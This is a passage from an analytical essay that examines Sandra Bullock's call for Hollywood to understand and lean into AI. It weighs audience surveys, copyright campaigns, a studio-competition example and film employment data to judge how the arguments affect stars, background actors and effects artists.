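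### Kathleen Kennedy's group

Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *E.T.* and a former head of Lucasfilm, and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute began organising private meetings about AI in November 2023. The participants included film-makers, actors, studio executives and people from technology companies. In August 2026, a larger gathering of 120 people produced the group's first public statement, which Rushfield (2026) published in *First Look*. Rushfield had attended the earlier meetings after agreeing to keep them off the record.

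The group argues that Hollywood should stop treating all AI as the same, because the term now covers both familiar editing tools and machine-made performances that replace actors. It proposes the name "Human Generative Workflows" for work in which people keep detailed creative control over generative AI.

Of the three efforts, Kennedy's meetings come closest to the understanding Bullock asked for, since the guests spent nearly three years watching demonstrations and agreeing on vocabulary. Mira Lane, a Google vice-president who joined the meetings, told Rushfield that many people think AI "is *happening* to them". The meetings were meant to help overcome that feeling.

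The framework is not binding, even on the people who helped write it. An actor cannot take a studio to arbitration for ignoring it, and outsiders cannot hold most participants to it because the full list of names is secret. It could still have some effect if a union or studio used its definitions in a contract.

Anyone who did so would need to add terms on jobs and consent, because human control does not guarantee either. Liman's film, for example, had no conventional lighting department, but it might well qualify as a Human Generative Workflow because Scholl and Braham appear to have had close control over its images.

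## Does AI's arrival mean Hollywood should adopt it?

Bullock did not set out an argument for adopting AI, but her answer suggests one. This reconstruction fills in steps that she left out:

1. AI is here to stay.
2. People who understand AI can shape its use.
3. AI has good uses in film.
4. Caution can limit the bad uses.
5. Hollywood should therefore lean into AI.

Bullock came closest to stating the third and fourth premises. She said that AI is here and that "we" must understand it, but not that it would stay or what understanding it would achieve. If leaning in only means accepting that AI exists, the first premise is enough. If it means that studios should use AI much more widely, the argument becomes controversial and needs the further premise that wide use would turn out better than the alternatives, such as learning about AI and mostly declining to use it.

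### Whether AI is here to stay

AI will almost certainly survive, and film companies already use it. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of California's creative industries by a Los Angeles art school, cites a Census Bureau survey in which 43% of US film and sound recording businesses used AI for some part of their work, compared with 20% of all US businesses. But several production studios told the college that they used it mainly for office tasks such as email and billing, which are not the uses that worry actors.

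The A.V. Club complained that "AI normalization is sweeping Hollywood". It grouped Bullock with Ben Affleck, Soderbergh and the actress and producer Reese Witherspoon, who said in 2024 that AI is "here to stay, so get used to it". Such talk can be partly self-fulfilling, because a costume designer who keeps hearing from Oscar winners that AI is inevitable may not bother to object when a studio proposes it. That worry is fair when many famous people say the same thing, but Bullock's few sentences can have added only a little to the effect.

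The A.V. Club also found it suspicious that stars were promoting AI just when the AI business seemed to be in trouble. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was then closing its video generator, Sora. But by October 2026 Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks, had announced a studio devoted to AI, according to TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’*. He said AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier. An AI-generated trailer called *The Gifted* had also just won a competition that puts $2.5 million towards turning it into a feature film.

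Audiences may not share this enthusiasm. *AI & Media* (2026), a July report from the entertainment data company Luminate, draws on a survey of Americans about AI in films, television and music. People were more wary than interested, and viewers were most uncomfortable when AI generated a whole work or replaced a human performance. Luminate's public summary gives no percentages or sample size, so it doesn't show how strong this resistance is.

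Bentley University and Gallup asked US adults whether it was acceptable for businesses to use AI in advertisements if they clearly disclosed it. Most accepted it for brainstorming and early drafts (75%) and for the final text, images or video (53%), but 62% said it was unacceptable to create people or voices with AI. The main objection was therefore to artificial people rather than to AI in general, which fits Luminate's finding. Film audiences might be more accepting because they already pay to watch fiction, or less accepting because many come to see a particular actor.

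Studios can't count on younger audiences to be more open to AI than older ones. The Pew Research Center found that 53% of US adults under 30 would like a song less if they learned that AI had written it, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over.

People don't always behave as they tell pollsters they will, but music streaming data is consistent with the polls. About 44% of the tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer each day are AI-generated, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Those tracks account for less than 3% of streams, and Deezer considers most of those streams fraudulent, so genuine listening to AI music makes up less than 1.5% of all streams.

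An industry can still choose how to respond to a technology that is here to stay. Politano (2026) recalls in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* how the band Metallica and the record industry sued the file-sharing service Napster into bankruptcy. File-sharing continued anyway, which supports Bullock's premise, and the value of recorded music fell until companies such as Spotify could offer huge catalogues for a small monthly fee. But the record companies licensed their music to services that paid for it rather than leaning into Napster, and musicians came to rely more on concerts.

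### Understanding AI without embracing it

The day after the interview, Andrews (2026) agreed in *Sandra Bullock’s Comments About A.I. Show the Danger of Ignorance*, an article for the pop-culture site Nerdbot, that people should learn about AI, if only to see how destructive it is. But he saw "a huge difference" between learning about AI and leaning into it. He is right. A union negotiator, for example, might study digital replicas closely in order to restrict them.

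Andrews also accused Abdy of using Bullock's comments to justify AI in film-making. Abdy did say "like Sandra said" twice, though one of the words she attributed to Bullock, "acknowledge", was Abdy's own suggestion from a moment earlier. Bullock's fame probably made the studio's position sound friendlier, whether or not she intended that.

The second premise is also weak because knowledge does not bring power. An editor may understand an AI tool perfectly and still lose her job to it. Otis College interviewed more than 20 creative professionals and found that workers do have some influence. A supervisor may know how a shot should look but need an artist's judgement to get it. An artist who dislikes a tool can give up on it after two failed attempts, while one who believes in it will keep trying. But this influence lasts only as long as the employer needs the artist, so it is a weak substitute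 for a contract.

Witherspoon made a more direct appeal for learning AI on 15 April, the day before Bullock spoke. In an Instagram video, she described asking ten women at a book club whether they used AI. Three did, but only one confidently, according to Bloomberg Law's *Women Worry That Admitting They Use AI Will Hurt Them at Work* (2026). Witherspoon concluded that 70% of the group was "not keeping up". She also told her followers that women's jobs were three times more likely to be automated and that women used AI 25% less than men.

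Many of Reese Witherspoon's followers were angry. Critics raised AI's effects on jobs, creativity and the environment, according to The Express Tribune's *Reese Witherspoon on backlash over AI comments* (2026). She replied that she did not believe computers should replace humanity. She also said that nobody was paying her, according to rova's *Reese Witherspoon responds to backlash over AI stance* (2026). Fortune (2026) described the row as part of a divide between business leaders, who are "all in" on AI, and the rest of the population.

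Braine notes in *Reese Witherspoon clarifies AI stance amid backlash over comments* that Witherspoon's figure on automation matches findings by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. But the figure covers women's work in general, not film, and doesn't show that learning AI would help. If software can do a woman's whole job, knowing how to use it may help her find another job but not keep the one she has. Weeks had shared the video approvingly but, in *Everyone's mad at Reese Witherspoon because she told women to learn AI*, came to prefer a message about learning to think critically about AI. That is closer to what Bullock said, since she called for both understanding and caution and did not warn anyone about falling behind.

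### Good uses and the work behind them

Andrews disputes that AI is a tool. He argues that a hammer does something nobody could safely do by hand, whereas AI does work that other people could do, only faster, more cheaply and while "poaching the work of others". But this argument would also rule out mechanical diggers, which are tools even though people with shovels could do the same work.

His examples are more persuasive than his definition. He sees little harm in someone using AI to picture a bedroom with new furniture, but objects to a film-maker who generates a background instead of hiring an artist. The difference is that the artist loses work. The third premise still holds because some uses are harmless, but it supports leaning into only those uses.

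The complaint about poaching goes further, because it covers even a harmless picture made in a bedroom. If a company trained its software on artists' work without permission, the picture still depends on that work. On 22 January 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists and media organisations, launched a campaign about this called "Stealing Isn't Innovation". Hundreds of people signed, including the actors Cate Blanchett, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scarlett Johansson, whose likeness had appeared in the fake *Jurassic World* clip.

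The campaign these signatories joined demands that companies not train AI on unlicensed creative work, according to the Authors Guild, whose members include several of them. The List's *Sandra Bullock Tainted Her Reputation With This Hot Take* describes their position more broadly, presenting them as peers of Bullock who are against AI in the arts. The campaign's declaration praises AI companies that have made licensing deals and says "it is possible to have it all", meaning both rapid progress in AI and respect for creators' rights, as Complete Music Update (2026) reported. Someone could therefore sign it and agree with all of Bullock's answer.

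| | Learn about AI? | Use AI? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock | Yes | Yes, constructively | Caution, with no rule specified |
| Witherspoon | Yes, urgently, especially women | Yes | Computers should not replace humanity |
| The campaign | Not its subject | Yes | Companies must license what they train on |
| Andrews | Yes, to see the harm | Not in place of artists | Actors and studios should push against it |

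Bullock, Witherspoon, Andrews and the campaign all accept that AI can do harm, and none expects it to disappear. They differ mainly over who should act. Witherspoon asks individuals to learn, the campaign asks technology companies to pay, and Andrews asks the film industry to hold back. Bullock's "we" could include any of these groups.

The campaign's case is compatible with the third premise, but it adds a cost that Bullock did not mention. The campaign argues that existing deals prove a market for licensed work is viable, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026). The deals show that some AI companies can afford to pay some copyright owners, but not that the money reaches the performers and artists, who often don't own the copyright in films they worked on.

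### Why caution may need a shared rule

A careful person can still fall victim to fraud, whereas a careful studio may lose money if its rivals are less careful.

Suppose studios A and B each have $50 million for a thriller, and the two films will earn the studios $120 million in total. (These figures are invented.) If a studio pays artists to create its backgrounds, it uses its whole budget. If it replaces those artists with AI, it saves $10 million and spends that on extra advertising. If only one studio advertises more, it takes $15 million of income from the other. Otherwise, each earns $60 million.

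| Who replaces the artists | A's profit | B's profit | Total paid to the artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither studio | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Only B | −$5 million | $25 million | $10 million |
| Both studios | $10 million | $10 million | $0 |

Studios A and B each earn $15 million more by using AI, whatever the other does. Both therefore use it, their extra advertising cancels out, and they make the same profit as if neither had. A studio that refuses alone earns $15 million less, but a rule barring both from using AI would leave their profits unchanged and let the artists keep their $20 million.

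The result depends on the assumptions. If the savings from AI made films better or tickets cheaper, audiences would lose those benefits under a rule against it. If a third studio abroad could ignore the rule, A and B might both lose income to that studio. And if AI put off enough viewers to cost a film more than $15 million, each studio would do better not to use it, even without a rule.

Some businesses already find it worthwhile to refuse AI. An art director at a video game studio told Otis College that the studio doesn't use AI at all, partly because game fans are "pretty aggressively not into it". Film audiences can't exert the same pressure unless they know which films used AI, and Politano notes that media companies are coy about this. Clear labels would help a studio that wanted to make human work a selling point.

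Competing studios would also risk breaking US antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to shun AI. A contract negotiated with a union carries less legal risk, and it can bind many producers at once, as the 2026 SAG-AFTRA agreement does. According to Duke University, IATSE, the union for film crews, published principles in 2023 that accept its members' use of AI as a tool, as long as they do not lose jobs. Such a principle would protect artists in the example only if both studios had to follow it.

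The fourth premise is therefore plausible if "caution" includes rules that bind competitors, but much weaker if "caution" means that each studio should be careful on its own. The example also shows that the industry has options besides leaning in or refusing. A rule could forbid studios from replacing the artists but still let the artists use AI.

### Whether a star is the right person to say it

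Joshua Malina, an actor best known for the television series *Scandal*, replied to Bullock on X: "Spoken like someone who is truly unconcerned about losing her job," The List reported. His remark doesn't show that her argument is wrong, but it is relevant to how far to trust her judgement. If her advice turns out badly, most of the harm will fall on other people, so she has less reason than they do to look for its flaws.

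Bullock and Abdy both had a commercial interest in *Practical Magic 2*, and Abdy also ran a company that could save money with AI. These interests are a good reason not to take the premises on their word, but don't make the premises false. Bullock and Abdy's critics have interests too, since a working actor may gain from rules that limit AI.

Malina also assumes in his joke that AI threatens film jobs, if not Bullock's. The industry has lost jobs. The table shows seasonally adjusted employment in US film and video production for selected months, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

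| Month | Production jobs | Context |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak, a month before the release of ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Before the strikes |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | After both strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | No strike |
| January 2026 | 200,200 | No strike |
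| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

Production lost 103,900 jobs from the peak to February 2026, or 36%. The timing does not suggest that AI was the main cause. Employment had already fallen by 55,700, more than half the total decline, by January 2023. That was two months after ChatGPT came out, too soon for a chatbot to have replaced that many film workers. Employment rose slightly between November 2024 and January 2026, when AI video tools were improving fast. The bureau attributes part of the decline since 2023 to the strikes. AI was one of the issues in those strikes, so it may have indirectly led to some job losses.

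These payroll figures leave out self-employed people, such as an illustrator who loses a commission to AI. In a neighbouring trade, almost half of the British illustrators in a recent survey said they had lost work to generative AI, according to Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026).

Otis College made the most thorough attempt to separate AI from other causes of job losses. It found that California's film, television and sound jobs fell by 29.6% between late 2022 and 2025, and concluded that AI was not responsible. Its researchers estimated how many creative jobs the state would have lost if it had followed the US economy and the national trend in each creative industry. That accounted for about half of the 114,000 jobs lost across all creative industries, and they attributed the other 57,000 to conditions in California, such as high costs.

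This calculation cannot rule out AI, because AI could be one reason for the national trend. The researchers therefore used three published measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. The most exposed quarter of creative occupations in California gained jobs faster than the state's overall economy, while actors and dancers, whom the college considered less exposed, lost jobs. California also did not fall further behind the rest of the country in the industries most exposed to AI.

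The study is good evidence against the claim that AI caused most of the losses up to 2025. It is weaker evidence that AI caused none:

- One exposure measure dates from 2021 and another concerns language models, so they may miss what video generators can do. An actor's job looks safe from a program that writes text, but not from one that can produce a synthetic performer.
- The exposed occupations include software developers, whose growth could hide losses among artists.
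- The breakdown of California's losses doesn't add up. The study puts the largest loss in any of its nine sectors at 4,500 jobs, which would make at most 40,500 rather than 57,000.
- One video editor told the researchers that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor, only talk of "great tools". That sounds like a lost job, although the study says AI is replacing tasks rather than workers.

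Work leaving Los Angeles is a better-documented cause. Cinema film production there fell 52% between 2019 and 2025, according to a county report cited in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). The report attributed more than three-quarters of the drop to lost market share. The county's share of US streaming series also fell, from 34.6% to 23.6%.

But when a film moves from California to Georgia, its jobs move with it and the national total stays the same. The national total fell, so work must also have gone abroad, disappeared or needed fewer people. Some of it did disappear, since the number of US streaming series dropped from 539 in 2022 to 414 in 2025. Luminate (2026) reported in May that many production centres outside Los Angeles were struggling too. None of these sources gives a national figure for jobs that moved abroad, so nobody can subtract those jobs from the total loss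 and attribute the rest to AI.

Politano is more inclined to suspect AI. He counts more than 100,000 film and television jobs lost over four years, nearly a third of the total, but says proving AI's exact share is extremely difficult. His best evidence is that every branch of the digital arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. AI could explain that pattern, but so could audiences returning to live events after the pandemic and spending more time on social media. Two days later, Wilkins (2026) gave an analysis of similar losses a much firmer headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*.

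AI could more plausibly have contributed to the most recent job losses. Film and sound recording lost 3,600 jobs in June 2026 alone (Manfredi, 2026, *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June*), and Politano found that losses across the creative industries had sped up in recent months. Otis College's data end in 2025, before Katzenberg thought the technology was good enough for a studio. But there are other causes. Hall cites a report that the merger of Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount could put about 6,000 jobs at risk worldwide.

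Malina's point holds even if AI has caused few of the losses so far. When work is scarce, people find it harder to turn down a job over how it uses AI, and an editor who has worked three months in the past year can't refuse one as easily as Bullock can.

### A star, a background actor and an effects artist

A star like Bullock can lean into AI on her own terms. She could license a digital replica for one scene and refuse it for another, and as a producer she might also share in any savings. Witherspoon has acknowledged how much a performer's position matters, saying in December 2025 that she did not think her career would be possible if she were starting out today (Lake, 2025, *Reese Witherspoon says, ‘I don’t think my career would be possible’*). She still thought that "incredibly talented people will always rise", but that is easier to believe for someone who has already succeeded.

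For a background actor, who might fill out a crowd scene, the advice is much less useful. Fear that studios would replace such actors with AI was a major issue in the 2023 strike. Learning to use an image generator won't get him hired by a studio that has decided to generate its crowds. For him, leaning in could simply mean agreeing to be scanned. If, for example, a studio needs him for five days but scans him on the first and uses the replica afterwards, he loses four days' pay unless his contract covers the replica's work. He needs to understand AI mainly so that he knows what he is signing.

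Effects artists have the best reason to take Bullock's advice literally. Otis College found that AI already handles some routine tasks well, such as removing wires from stunt footage or tracing an actor's outline frame by frame. Dean (2026) reports in *AI might kill humanity in 10 years* that the head of the software company Autodesk says disruption in animation and effects is already happening. Artists who can direct and correct these tools may be more employable than those who can't.

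Using AI tools does not always save work. The owner of an effects company told Otis College about a television production where 15 artists were "fixing the AI", which cost enough to wipe out the savings. When the tools do save time, artists may end up doing more work for the same pay. Workers described employers who responded with tighter deadlines and bigger workloads, and one animator called the result "an arms race".

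Being seen to use AI is also risky. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of creative workers used it, with higher rates among those who could "afford to take the risk". One video editor told Otis College that they kept quiet about using AI for fear of seeming "expendable". The college suggests that employers promise not to lay people off while they try the tools. Without such a promise, an artist who learns to finish a shot in half the time has good reason not to tell anyone.
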